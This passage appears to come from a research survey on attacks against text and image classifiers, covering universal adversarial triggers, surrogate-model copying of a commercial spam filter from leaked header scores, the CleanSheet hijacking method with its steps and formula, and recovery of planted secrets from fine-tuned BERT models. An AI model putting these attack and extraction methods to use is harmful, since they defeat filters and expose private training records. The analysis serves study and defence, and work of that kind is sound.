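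The failures were on CNNs trained on Yelp reviews. Against one of them, the 2019 search succeeded every time and both single-text versions failed every time. The better version also varied from model to model, so an attacker would have to try both. An attacker who has the weights can do that by running the model on just a few more texts.

These experiments indicate that anyone who holds the weights can usually find triggers without the training set. Singla and colleagues go further and conclude that an attacker can start from "either dataset or a well-trained model". The evidence is stronger for the model than for the dataset, since words chosen by counting failed on several tasks where gradient searches succeeded. A company that publishes a classifier's weights may have good reasons to withhold the labelled examples, such as privacy, but it should not expect withholding them to give much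 protection from triggers.

The conclusion does not extend to a service that returns only labels or scores. Singla and colleagues mention Google's sentiment service as a setting where the training data are private, and say their method needs only the embedding layer and the model's outputs. In practice it also needs gradients, which an attacker with query access can't compute from scores alone.

### Scores in an email header

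An attacker who can query the model can test words directly, as in the spam experiments of 2005, or collect its outputs and train a surrogate model on them. The second approach worked against Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), anyone could build a "copy-cat" classifier by collecting the scores that versions up to 8 September 2019 wrote into message headers, then use the copy to learn how to write emails that receive better scores.

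The attack on Proofpoint's email filter did not require the filter's training data, because the researchers could use their own emails as examples and the filter's scores as labels. It also did not require a public testing service. Proofpoint put the scores in a message header, mainly so that customers could see how the filter had scored a message, but some mail systems returned that header to outsiders in bounce messages, the automatic replies to undeliverable mail.

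In Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company accepted that the issue affected all versions of the product but rated it 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. The entry in INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same figure, along with 4.3, or medium, on an older version of the scale. Proofpoint made several arguments:

- The copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam.
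- The company updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient.
- The engine in question only detected spam, and other parts of the system dealt with malware.

The updates and the second engine would make a copy less useful, because the attacker would be studying a filter that had since changed or was only one of several. The argument about malware is weaker, since a fraudulent email can do harm without carrying any. Proofpoint also had an interest in a low rating. Neither its response nor the official record states how many unwanted emails a copy would help to get through. The case therefore shows that people can copy a deployed filter from its scores, but not how much damage they could do with the copy.

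Proofpoint recommended a setting that stops mail to invalid addresses from producing these bounces, and customers could also remove the score header. Both measures cut off the supply of labels without changing the classifier.

An operator also has the best chance of noticing the attack while the labels are being collected, because every score requires a message to pass through the filter. The operator can't see the later stages. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, which makes it difficult to prevent. It distinguishes stand-in models trained on gathered data from ones copied through repeated queries, and only the copying requires contact with the victim.

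Attackers can also combine a surrogate with a few queries to the target model. Wallace and colleagues removed tokens from the question-answering strings they had built on one model, checking the effect on the ELMo-based model. The shortened "why" string succeeded on 72.9% of questions, up from 49.7%, and the "where" string on 51.3%, up from 30.7%. The strings improved because the queries allowed the researchers to find and drop tokens that suited only the first model.

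### Triggers that read like English

Attacks with full access to the model have so far produced strings that no one would write. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, point out that a crude filter based on word frequency could catch them. The words in one such string, "zoning tapping fiennes", occur an average of 14 times each in the SST data, compared with about 6,700 times for the words in ordinary inputs. High-LMI words are common, so they would be harder to catch this way.

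To get more natural triggers, Song and colleagues used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. They used the victim model's gradients to adjust the numbers instead of picking words one by one, and kept the numbers close to their starting values so that the phrase stayed reasonably fluent. After 256 separate attempts, they chose the trigger with the best balance of damage and fluency.

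The resulting triggers are more fluent than meaningful. One of them, "The accident forced the empty windows shut down", lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive SST reviews from 89% to 27%, while an eight-word trigger from the 2019 method lowered it to 16%. On negative reviews, a natural trigger lowered accuracy from 83% to 9%, compared with 3% for the 2019 method. The natural triggers also transferred from the LSTM to a BERT classifier, where accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

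When people compared the two kinds of trigger without any surrounding text, they chose the new kind as more natural 78% of the time and the old kind 11%. They judged 44% of texts with a new trigger to be natural, compared with 23% of texts with an old trigger and 83% of unaltered texts. Most texts with a new trigger therefore still looked odd or doubtful to people asked to check them.

A fluent trigger is harder to spot than a meaningless string but more likely to change the correct label. On SNLI, starting hypotheses with "some black women taking the photo last month" reduced the model's accuracy on entailment pairs to zero. But few premises mention women taking a photo last month, so a hypothesis that begins this way usually no longer follows from its premise, and the model's new answer may be correct.

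### The four attacks compared

The table compares data-only attacks with the three that need the model or its answers. All four do well on SNLI entailment pairs, where a single word is enough. The SNLI figures come from several studies with similar but not identical models, so small differences between them mean little. The attacks differ more clearly on the harder tests, but only the two contract results share both a victim model and a measure.

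| | Data-only | Query access | Full model access | Data-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the builder needs | Labelled training texts | Labels or scores for submitted texts | Weights, vocabulary and sample inputs | Weights and vocabulary |
| Cost | One count of the words | About 3,000 to 69,000 test messages in the spam experiments | Repeated gradient computations | The same, plus one text or a few hundred synthetic ones |
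| Contact with the victim while building | None | Every query, which the operator can log | None once the attacker has a copy | None once the attacker has a copy |
| Accuracy on SNLI entailment pairs after one added word (about 90% before) | 1% to 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% to 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Harder test | Contract detector still catches about 60% of unfair clauses | 9 to 59 added words get half of the blocked spam through | Contract detector still catches 14% to 23% | ALBERT still labels 45% to 62% of sentence pairs correctly |
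| How the triggers look | Ordinary words if ranked by LMI, but an odd string | Depends on the words the attacker tries | Usually nonsense, more fluent with a text generator | Nonsense |

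## How much of the training data an attacker needs

In the data-only attacks described so far, the attacker had the whole training set. A real leak might expose only part of it, and an attacker with no leaked records may be able to collect and label similar texts. If such texts work as well as the victim's own records, keeping those records secret won't stop the attack.

### Counting words in part of a training set

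In the invented corpus of 10,000 clauses, the share of fair clauses among those containing "information" was 7.4 standard errors above chance. This gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an attacker who only counts words would typically see 5.2 standard errors with a random half of the corpus and 2.3 with a random tenth. Roughly one unrelated word in a hundred reaches 2.3 by luck. The attacker's list would therefore include some useless words if it came from a tenth of the corpus, but half the corpus would give much the same list as the whole.

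An attacker who has only part of the corpus is more likely to miss rare words. "Berlin", for example, occurs in only five clauses, and a random tenth of the corpus has a 59% chance of containing none of them.

Clauses from other companies' contracts would work nearly as well for "information", provided those companies also use the word mostly in fair clauses. They would not help with "berlin", which is associated with fairness only by chance in this training data. A leak would probably consist of whole contracts. Since each company repeats its own phrases, an attacker would learn less from the clauses in ten leaked contracts than from the same number of clauses drawn at random.

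Counting is a crude way to use the data. An attacker with labelled examples can also train surrogate models and optimize a trigger on them, but it's much harder to calculate how many examples this requires.

### CleanSheet

The fullest test of attacks with partial knowledge of the training data is on image classifiers. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CleanSheet, an attack that uses some or all of the victim model's training data, without access to the model. It produces one pattern that the attacker can paste onto any image to get a chosen label.

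A poisoner makes a model link a planted pattern with a label. Ge and colleagues point out that ordinary training data create similar links. Pictures labelled "elephant" tend to show tusks, a trunk and large ears, and an accurate classifier has to rely on such features. A pattern that adds enough of these features to a picture of something else should work like a planted trigger, even though nobody altered the training set.

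The attack has four steps:

1. Train several surrogates with different architectures on the known data. Ge and colleagues used four.
2. After each pass through the data, make the most accurate surrogate the teacher. The others then learn from its probabilities as well as from the correct labels. A probability of 20% for "dog" on a picture of a cat carries information that the label "cat" leaves out.
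3. While the surrogates are still learning, adjust the trigger on each of them in turn, average the results, and repeat.
4. Paste the finished trigger onto new images and give them to the victim.

The pasting step has a simple formula:

T(x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ

Here x is the image, Δ is the pattern, M is a mask that marks where the pattern goes, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image where M is 1 and leaves it alone where M is 0. The attacker looks for the M and Δ that minimize

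Eₓ[L(ỹ, f(T(x)))] + λD(M)

This is the average loss from the gradient search for words, with a surrogate f in place of the victim, plus a penalty on large triggers. D(M) measures the size of the mask, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of testing replacement words.

The attack includes the second and third steps because a trigger that works on one surrogate often fails on the victim. The surrogate may have overfitted its data, or the two models may have learned different features. Ge and colleagues measured how much each step helps by running the attack without it. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object, against victims with four architectures.

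| How the attacker used the data | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain surrogates | 53% | 43% | 47% | 25% |
| Surrogates that teach one another | 80% | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| Trigger adjusted on each surrogate in turn | 89% | 89% | 82% | 52% |
| Both | 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% |

A useless trigger would score about 10% here, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. So the attacker got only a moderately good trigger from the training data alone, and the method accounted for the rest of the attack's success.

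Ge and colleagues also tested two older universal attacks, which spread a faint disturbance over the whole image. These succeeded on 78% to 98% of images against the surrogate model they were built on, but their average success rates against other models were only 30% and 38%. The comparison favours CleanSheet somewhat, because the older attacks limit how much each pixel can change. In a survey of 20 people, about 86% noticed CleanSheet's triggers, but more than 95% could still name the object in the picture. Many took the trigger for a watermark or a reflection.

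### From all the records to none of them

When the attacker had all the training data, CleanSheet's success rate averaged 98.7% across 18 CIFAR-10 models and 97.5% across 18 models for CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. It averaged 91.8% on road signs, 95.0% on house numbers, and about 73% on four models that recognize spoken commands.

To test an attacker who knows only part of the training data, Ge and colleagues split each CIFAR training set into ten parts and gave some to the attacker and some to a single victim model. The table shows the results for a victim trained on the first half of the data.

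| Attacker's share of the whole collection | Attacker's share of the victim's images | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 94.70% | 90.99% |
| 80% | 60% | 94.61% | 80.87% |
| 70% | 40% | 89.77% | 89.28% |
| 60% | 20% | 91.64% | 51.26% |
| 50% | None | 93.88% | 75.81% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who had none of the victim's images did about as well as one who had most of them. On CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate dropped more but erratically, and an attacker with none of the victim's images did better than one with a fifth of them. The lowest success rate in the experiment was 39.11%, when attacker and victim each had 60% of CIFAR-100, so that the attacker had a third of the victim's images.

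Ge and colleagues do not address that figure. They write that success on CIFAR-100 is always high, rises with overlap, and can reach about 90% with no overlap. The 90% fits CIFAR-10 but not CIFAR-100.

The low figures may be due to one weak trigger. The attacker with the last 60% of CIFAR-100 did worse than the other four attackers against every victim, as you would expect if the team built one trigger per attacker and this attacker's turned out badly. They don't report repeating the experiment with new triggers, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation is luck. An attacker with fewer of the victim's images also has fewer images overall, and the design doesn't separate these two effects.

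Success also depended on the victim model. Against victims trained on 80% or 90% of CIFAR-100, all five attackers succeeded more than 94% of the time, including one who had about half of the victim's images. Ge and colleagues say that less accurate victims are easier to attack, but the two most accurate victims here were the easiest.

In a further test, they split CIFAR-10 so that the attacker's and the victim's images had different distributions. The attack's average success rate over 18 victims was still 95.43%, though the rate for one victim was only 77.21%. They suggest this is because an elephant has tusks and a trunk whichever collection the picture comes from. However, their splitting method normally varies how many images of each class each side gets. If they used it that way, both sides still had the same kind of picture of each object, and the test doesn't show how well the attack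 would work with photos from a different source.

In the test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the attacker had about a tenth of the training data: all the training images for 100 classes, including the target class. The target label was among the victim's five most likely answers for 70.3% of images and was the top answer for about 43%. The attacker therefore didn't need images from the other 900 classes, but the test doesn't show whether a tenth of the target class's images would have been enough.

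Access to the victim also made a large difference. For one ImageNet model, it raised the share of images whose top answer was the target label from 53.82% to 98.56%.

### Missing records or missing weights?

In 2018, Suciu and colleagues had reached a conclusion about partial data that was less favorable to the attacker. Their four-part framework, FAIL, lets researchers weaken an attacker in one respect at a time. They applied it to an attack that alters single images of handwritten digits to get a chosen wrong label, and made 100 attempts per condition.

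An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time. An attacker who trained a surrogate model on 70% of the training images succeeded 18% of the time. Attackers who had 80% of the images plus new ones from the same source succeeded 18% to 19% of the time. Suciu and colleagues infer that success "sharply declines with fewer victim training instances available".

Their figures don't establish this, because the attacker with full knowledge also had the victim's weights. A direct test would give the attacker all the images and the right architecture but require training a copy. In the two closest conditions, the attacker apparently had all the training images but used a surrogate with a different architecture. The attack succeeded 20% of the time when the surrogate had narrower layers than the victim and 10% of the time when it had one layer fewer. So having every image did not help much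 without the weights, and most of the drop from 80% probably comes from using a surrogate at all.

The same study has a better comparison between real records and similar ones, although it concerns poisoning. The attack targeted a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps. The attacker altered the training set so that the classifier would classify a chosen malicious app as harmless.

| Apps the attacker knew | Success |
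|---|---|
| All 85,148 training apps | 50% |
| 8,514 of the training apps | 27% |
| 8,514 other apps from the same source | 21% |
| 43,865 other apps from the same source | 29% |

With the same number of apps, an attacker gained six percentage points by using the real training records instead of similar apps, but could make up the difference by collecting about five times as many similar apps. This advantage should be smaller for triggers than for poisoning, because a trigger only has to exploit what the finished model has learned. A poisoner's altered apps work partly because similar apps are already in the training set, so it helps to know exactly which ones are there.

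Suciu and colleagues also warn that success may not rise steadily with the attacker's knowledge. Their example is a poisoning attack on an image classifier that could have succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew 70% of the records, and 74% when the attacker knew all of them. That difference could easily be chance, since there were 100 targets.

### Attackers who collect their own data

In principle, an attacker with enough similar examples doesn't need the training set. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that one who has as many similar examples as the victim model was trained on can train a comparable surrogate model, which makes withholding the training data "meaningless". Researchers call an attack no-box if the attacker has neither the training data nor any access to the model.

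Such attacks can work with very few examples. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, trained small models on tens of images from the victim's subject area. Images altered using these models reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity recognition service to 15.40%. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) uses no data or surrogate models. Its method removes fine detail from an image and adds noise, and the paper reports an average success rate of 98.13% on ten ImageNet models.

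These results provide little evidence about universal triggers, because the attacks alter each image separately and any wrong answer seems to count as a success. Guessed words also caused errors in inference models more reliably than they produced a chosen label.

The source of the attacker's training examples may matter less than the choice of surrogate model. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and trained 72 models. Attacks transferred fairly well between models with the same architecture, even when one was trained on Bing's pictures and the other on Google's. They hardly worked when the architectures differed. The models were fine-tuned versions of well-known networks, so two with the same architecture probably also started from the same published weights.

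Newer studies also tend to vary the source of the attacker's data. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal disturbances for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Disturbances optimized on ImageNet pictures succeeded 69.2% of the time on average over eight classification tasks, compared with 65.4% for those optimized on another collection, MSCOCO. The choice of surrogate models mattered more than the choice of dataset. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) warns that models trained to resist altered images can make especially good surrogates. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) uses the 2023 design to test detectors of faked images against attackers who have either the victim's dataset or a different one. Unlike CleanSheet's experiment, none of the three studies gives the attacker a growing share of the victim's own records.

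### What this suggests for text

CleanSheet's triggers contain visible features of the target class that appear in any good sample of that class, which is probably why the attacker did not need the victim's own images. An attacker should likewise be able to find words like "amazing" in any collection of reviews, since they are common in favourable reviews everywhere.

Artifacts are different, because they depend on how people made the dataset. An attacker with a random half of SNLI would still find "nobody", even if the victim had trained on the other half, but an attacker who collected sentence pairs from ordinary writing might not. An accidental tie such as "berlin" may exist only in the victim's own records, but the contract study suggests that such words make poor triggers anyway.

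If this is right, an attacker rarely needs the exact records a text classifier was trained on. Part of the dataset, or another dataset made in the same way, should be enough. A leak would matter most when the dataset has strong, unusual patterns and nothing similar is public. Contracts fit this description poorly because online platforms publish their terms, although an attacker would still have to label the clauses.

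How much of the training data an attacker needs may also depend on the direction of the attack on contracts. Unfair clauses share a vocabulary, so contracts similar to the training data should be enough to build triggers that make fair clauses look unfair. Fair clauses are more varied and have no such shared vocabulary, so triggers that make unfair clauses look fair could depend more on which contracts the victim model was trained on.

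CleanSheet also suggests that counting words understates what an attacker could do with leaked text. Someone with the labelled clauses could fine-tune several copies of LEGAL-BERT and run the gradient search on all of them. This might find words like "testify", which counting would probably miss. But an attacker could fine-tune the same published model on other labelled contracts, so a stronger attack would not necessarily make the leaked records more valuable.

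To measure how much having the victim's own training records helps an attacker, researchers could train a victim model on 100,000 SNLI pairs and give three attackers 100,000 pairs each. One would get the victim's own pairs, another would get different pairs from SNLI, and the third would get pairs from the more varied MultiNLI. Each attacker would build triggers both by counting words and by training surrogate models. Repeating the test with 10,000 and 1,000 pairs would separate the effect of having less data from the effect of having different data, which CleanSheet's design could not do. Using several victims and several random draws of pairs would show how much the results vary by chance. Counting words in other contracts, the control missing from the contract study, would be a small version of this test.

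If the two attackers with SNLI pairs did equally well, an attacker would gain nothing from having the exact training records instead of others from the same collection. If both clearly beat the attacker with MultiNLI pairs, an attacker would need to know the habits of SNLI's crowd workers, and even a partial leak could reveal those habits.

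## What triggers and models reveal about the training data

Training data can also leak through the model, since anyone who studies a trained classifier may learn something about the examples behind it. There are three grades of disclosure:

- that a word goes with a label, as "information" goes with "fair" in the invented corpus of contract clauses;
- that a word occurred at all, such as "berlin";
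- that a particular record was in the training set, or what that record contained.

Revealing which words are typical of a class can do much less harm than revealing whose records were in the training set. An outsider who learns that "information" is typical of fair clauses learns nothing about any one contract. But if a hospital trains a classifier on the notes of patients with a certain disease, an outsider who can tell that a woman's notes were in the training set learns that she has the disease.

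### Trigger words as clues to word counts

Some classifiers have weights from which relative word frequencies in the training data can be calculated. The naive Bayes filter for contract clauses gave "information" a weight of 1.28, so anyone who has the filter can work out that the word is e^1.28, or 3.6, times as common in fair clauses as in unfair ones. A neural network has no table of such weights, but its triggers offer clues about these frequencies.

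The clearest example comes from AG-News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. Li and colleagues searched for triggers that make an LSTM label other stories as business news, and one they found was "quickinfo". It occurs 1,813 times in the training data, always in business stories, and is probably left over from web links to stock quotes. Someone who saw only the trigger could therefore guess something about where the business stories came from. Another trigger, "hellip", is the web code for an ellipsis and occurs 80 times, also only in business stories.

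Other trigger words are much worse guides to the data:

| Trigger word | Training data | Model | Occurrences | With the label the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "quickinfo" | AG-News | LSTM | 1,813 | 1,813 (100%) |
| "Spitzer" | AG-News | CNN | 238 | 220 (92%) |
| "giving" | Yelp reviews | LSTM | 12,057 | 8,184 (68%) |
| "restrain" | Yelp reviews | Self-attention | 41 | 8 (20%) |
| "mess" | Film reviews | Self-attention | 30 | 1 (3%) |
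| "pleasurable" | Film reviews | Self-attention | 4 | 0 |

An outsider would know the trigger words but not their counts in the training data. If they assumed that every trigger word was associated with the label in that data, they would be right about "quickinfo" but badly wrong about "mess".

Part of the reason is that these triggers were three words long, and a word may help only in combination with the others. Triggers can also depend on something other than the labelled data. Li and colleagues moved triggers between models that had learned from the same Yelp reviews but used different published word vectors. A trigger built on an LSTM with GloVe vectors was 73% as effective against a self-attention model with GloVe vectors as that model's own trigger. Against a self-attention model with FastText vectors, it had no success. The vectors, which come from other text, probably made the difference.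 On film reviews, however, triggers moved easily between models with GloVe and FastText vectors.

Even when a word is associated with a label, the trigger doesn't show how often the word occurred. "Quickinfo" ranks only 13,250th by PMI in the AG-News vocabulary because so many words, including rare ones, tie for the maximum score.

The synthetic texts that Singla and colleagues produced from a model's weights give similarly mixed evidence. The texts for film reviews contain "beautifully" and "dull", and those for contradictions in SNLI contain "sleeping", "naked" and "tv". These words are all above the 99.9th percentile of PMI for their class, but they are selected examples. Across all words in the texts, the average percentile was between 68 and 82, depending on the class and dataset, while words drawn at random from the vocabulary would average about 50. Words taken from such texts would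 therefore tend to be more closely tied to the label than random words, but many would have no strong tie to it.

Testing the words on real inputs gives firmer evidence of what the model depends on. Singla and colleagues took words from the synthetic contradictions and put them in front of real entailment hypotheses. "Nap" lowered the accuracy of the inference model ESIM from 91% to 2%, which fits the crowd workers' habit of contradicting a caption by writing that people are asleep. (The paper's text describes this test the other way round, but 91% is ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs.) Words from the synthetic entailments had much less effect, and the most effective one lowered accuracy on neutral pairs from 88% to 68%.

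Singla and colleagues suggest that a class whose words make poor triggers has fewer artifacts. This doesn't follow for entailment, because inference models predict it partly from word overlap, an artifact that a fixed trigger word can't reproduce.

### Words stored with the model

A trigger sometimes shows that a word occurred in the training data, whatever the word's label. Li and colleagues built the vocabularies of their non-BERT models from the training text, so any trigger word from those models, even "pleasurable", must have been in that text. Anyone who has the model can also learn this without a trigger, by reading its vocabulary.

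A classifier fine-tuned from BERT is different, because its vocabulary was fixed before it was trained on the labelled examples. The presence of "testify" in the contract detector's vocabulary is therefore no evidence that any labelled clause contained it.

Developers who build a vocabulary from their own text usually drop the rarest words. This makes the model smaller and should also remove strings that appear only once or twice, such as names, typing errors and passwords. A flaw in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, allowed these words to remain in the saved file.

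The flaw was in TfidfVectorizer, a tool that turns each text into a list of word counts and gives more weight to words found in fewer texts. A developer can tell it to ignore words that occur in too few or too many texts, but the tool still kept a list of those words in an attribute called `stop_words_`. Scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 1.5* (2024), warn that the rare words on this list might hold sensitive information without the model developer's knowledge. A simpler tool, CountVectorizer, had the same problem.

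The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-5206* (2024) gives passwords and keys as examples of what the list might contain. It covers versions of TfidfVectorizer up to 1.4.1.post1 and describes the list as holding every token in the training data, whereas the release notes mention only the discarded ones. The difference hardly matters to someone who has the saved file, because the file also contains the tool's vocabulary, which holds the words it kept.

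Suppose a firm trains a spam filter on its employees' email and ignores words found in fewer than five messages. If just one message contains a password, the filter doesn't use it, but anyone who gets the filter's file can read the password in its word list. They can't see which message it came from, the message's label or the surrounding words. Without that context, an ordinary word would reveal very little, but a password can still do harm.

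*CVE-2024-5206* (2024), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, rates this flaw 4.7 out of 10, or medium. The rating assumes that an attack requires local access to the system and is hard to carry out, but causes a high loss of confidentiality if it succeeds. The first two assumptions seem too optimistic for a classifier that its owner has put online for anyone to download.

Updating the library does not clean files that people saved earlier, so scikit-learn advises users to retrain their models or clear the attribute by hand, which is safe because the list was only for inspection. The correction applies only to discarded words, so a surname that occurs in enough of the training texts will still be in the vocabulary.

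### Testing for a record and rebuilding one

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a given record was in the training set. Its simplest form uses the model's loss on that record. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so a low loss on a review suggests that it was in the training set. But an easy review will have a low loss either way, so the attacker also needs to know what loss to expect on similar reviews that the model wasn't trained on.

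The attack should work best on models that perform much better on their training data than on new data. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty (2024), in *Footprints of Data in a Classifier*, measured this gap for many kinds of classifier. It was large for decision trees, random forests and simple neural networks, among others, and smaller for logistic regression and a form of naive Bayes. Unequal class sizes widened the gap in classifiers that were already prone to it, which may matter for the unbalanced contract data. The gap indicates that membership inference may be possible, but not how often it would succeed.

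A naive Bayes filter reveals how strongly each word is associated with each label. It may still reveal little about whether a particular message was in the training set, because one message among thousands hardly changes the weights of common words.

For the same reason, a working trigger does not prove that any particular record was in the training set. Proving membership requires evidence that would be different if the record had been absent. If you removed one of the SNLI contradictions that contain "nobody", the word would almost certainly still work as a trigger. In the CleanSheet experiments on images, attackers built triggers that worked on models even though they had none of those models' training images. A planted trigger does not even have to appear in the examples that created it, as with "James Bond".

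Reconstruction goes further than membership inference because the attacker tries to recover the content of a record. Most research on it concerns models that generate text. Elmahdy and Salem (2023) note in *Deconstructing Classifiers* that researchers have extracted personal information from GPT-2 models, while an attempt on a BERT model trained on clinical records was much less successful. A classifier seems even harder to attack, since it returns only a label.

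Elmahdy and Salem found a way round this for classifiers built on BERT. They planted 14 short sentences, known as canaries, in training sets of 10,000 Yelp reviews or Reddit comments, then fine-tuned BERT to predict a review's star rating or a comment's forum. One canary was "My social security number is 1974". Their attacker has the model's weights and knows the whole sentence except for one word, usually the last. The attack has four steps:

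1. Remove the part of the classifier that produces labels and put back the part of the original BERT that predicts missing words.
2. Give this hybrid the sentence with the unknown word blanked out, and collect its most likely guesses.
3. Discard punctuation and word fragments.
4. Put each remaining guess into the sentence, run the intact classifier, and rank the guesses by loss, with the lowest first.

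The last step applies the loss-based membership test to many versions of one sentence. An earlier attack had tried every word in the vocabulary, here 22,413 tokens. The hybrid needed up to 50 times fewer candidates, or about 450 in the best case.

Finding the right word does not always show that the classifier memorized it. For the grammatical canaries, the original BERT, which was not trained on them, needed fewer candidates than the hybrid. The hybrid did better on random strings such as "Johnstone doctrines raiding dispatch internship", which is better evidence that fine-tuning left a trace of the sentence. A copy fine-tuned on the same data without the canaries would be a stricter comparison than the original BERT. Filling one gap in a known sentence is far less than recovering an unknown document, though it could be enough if the missing word is a number someone wants to keep secret.

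Newer work recovers more about a training set as a whole, without identifying its records. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) considers a fine-tuned model whose owner has published the weights but not the data. It presents a method for selecting texts from a large collection so that a model trained on them performs close to the original. The selected texts "may or may not be the exact training data". This hardly matters to someone who wants to copy the model, but it means the method can't show whether a certain person's messages were in the training set.

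*WARP* (2026) estimates which kinds of text went into the fine-tuning data, and in what proportions. The method creates a series of models with weights between the original and fine-tuned ones, then infers the mixture from the changes across the series. In tests on a small GPT-2 model with AG-News data, it gave better estimates than the alternatives whether training had stopped early, finished normally or gone on too long. The proportions don't identify individual texts, so an estimate that a tenth of the data was sports news, for instance, would not show which stories were included.

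Both methods might help an attacker choose what text to collect for counting words. But they require the model's weights, and an attacker who has those can usually run a gradient search instead.

### Why differential privacy leaves word counts visible

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one record. It requires some randomness in how the result is produced. Suppose M is a randomized training procedure, and D₁ and D₂ are two training sets that differ by a single record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result t,

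Pr[M(D₁) = t] / Pr[M(D₂) = t] ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.105, so no model is more than 10.5% more likely to result from training with a given record than without it. Someone who examines the model can therefore learn very little about whether the training data included the record, which makes differential privacy a direct defence against membership inference.

The limit is looser for groups of records, rising to e^(kε) when two training sets differ by k records. For the five clauses that contain "berlin", it is e^0.5, or 1.65, which still gives them some protection. For the 970 fair clauses that contain "information", it is e^97, which is effectively no limit.

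A simple way to publish word counts with differential privacy is to add random noise to each one. At ε = 0.1, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 14. The 970 fair clauses with "information" might become 960 and the 30 unfair ones 40, and a reader would still see that the word goes with "fair". For "berlin", noise of that size would hide the true counts of 5 and 0. In the contract study, the words that fooled the detector were common ones like "information", so the noise would leave the attacker's best words visible. Some of them have to stay visible, because a classifier must learn connections between words and labels to work.

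Ateniese, Felici and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). They were concerned with trade secrets, such as the kind of speech a company had used to train its speech recognizer. Their attacker has the finished model and trains many similar ones, some on data with a certain property and some on data without it. The attacker then trains another classifier, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart by their internal parameters, and applies it to the company's model.

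In a test on speech recognition, Ateniese and colleagues used a meta-classifier to detect whether all the speakers in the training data had Indian accents. The best version was right in 306 of 314 cases. However, each case was the part of a recognizer that handles one sound, not a complete recognizer, and the training sets had either only Indian accents or none. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that a commercial product would be unlikely to use such biased data.

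They consider three ways of adding differential privacy, and argue that none of them stops this attacker:

- If the company alters the data before training, the attacker learns about the altered data, which are what made the model work.
- If the company adds noise to the model's answers, an attacker who has the software can switch the noise off.
- If the company adds noise during training, the model must still learn to classify correctly, so the main patterns survive.

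To check the last point, Ateniese and colleagues used a program that sorts network traffic into groups and represents each group by its center. They ran it on 70 training sets, some with traffic to Google and some without, first normally and then with differential privacy. Both times, plots of the centers looked clearly different depending on whether the data included Google traffic. They judged this by eye and give no error rate. They also didn't test word counts, though the arithmetic for "information" supports the same conclusion. With a small training set or very strong noise, the main patterns could also disappear, but the classifier would then lose accuracy.

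### Does training against attacks expose more data?

A developer worried about triggers might use adversarial training, which alters training examples to fool the model and teaches it to label them correctly. There is some evidence that this makes a model reveal more about its training data, though it comes from images. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) compared an adversarially trained classifier with two ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, the set of small photos used in the CleanSheet experiments.

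They tried to produce pictures of each class from the models alone. In the simplest of their three attacks, they started with a plain grey image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the model's score for a class such as "bird". An ordinary model classified the image as a bird after 3 adjustments, when it still didn't look like anything. The adversarially trained model took 1,136 adjustments, and the result looked much more like a bird. Adversarial training had apparently removed most of the meaningless patterns that raise an ordinary model's score, so the attack had to produce real features of the class.

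The pictures from the adversarially trained model were also closer to training images. The average distance to the nearest one was 82.4, compared with 97.1 for an ordinary model of the same design. But a resemblance to one training image doesn't show that the attack recovered that image, because a typical bird will resemble several. Much of what appeared was common to the whole class, such as blue sky behind planes and grass behind deer. The pictures of dogs, whose backgrounds vary more in the data, showed only contrasting colours. The attack therefore revealed artifacts of the training set more clearly than individual photos.

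The models' accuracy is weak evidence of how exposed they are to membership inference, which none of the three attacks tests. The adversarially trained model scored 99.7% on its training images and 78.5% on new ones, a gap of 21 points. The gap for the ordinary model of the same design was 11 points. If a larger gap makes membership inference easier, the adversarially trained model should be more exposed. But it also trained for twice as many passes through the data, which could account for some of the difference between the two gaps.

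The results may not carry over to text. An attacker can change pixels gradually but has to replace whole words, and the synthetic film reviews from ordinary models already contain recognizable words of praise and abuse. Training a text classifier to ignore inserted trigger words might even weaken the links it learns between single words and labels, which would leave less for an outsider to find.

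## Whether secrecy protects a classifier, and what else does

If leaked training data help attackers, as Xu and colleagues warn, the obvious remedy is to keep the data secret. Ge and colleagues recommend this. They call protecting information about the training data "the most effective and straightforward defense" against CleanSheet, and advise owners to encrypt the data, limit access to people they trust and avoid revealing where the data came from. The argument behind this advice has three premises and a conclusion:

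1. Knowing the training data makes attacks stronger.
2. Attackers have no substitute that works equally well.
3. The owner can keep the data secret.
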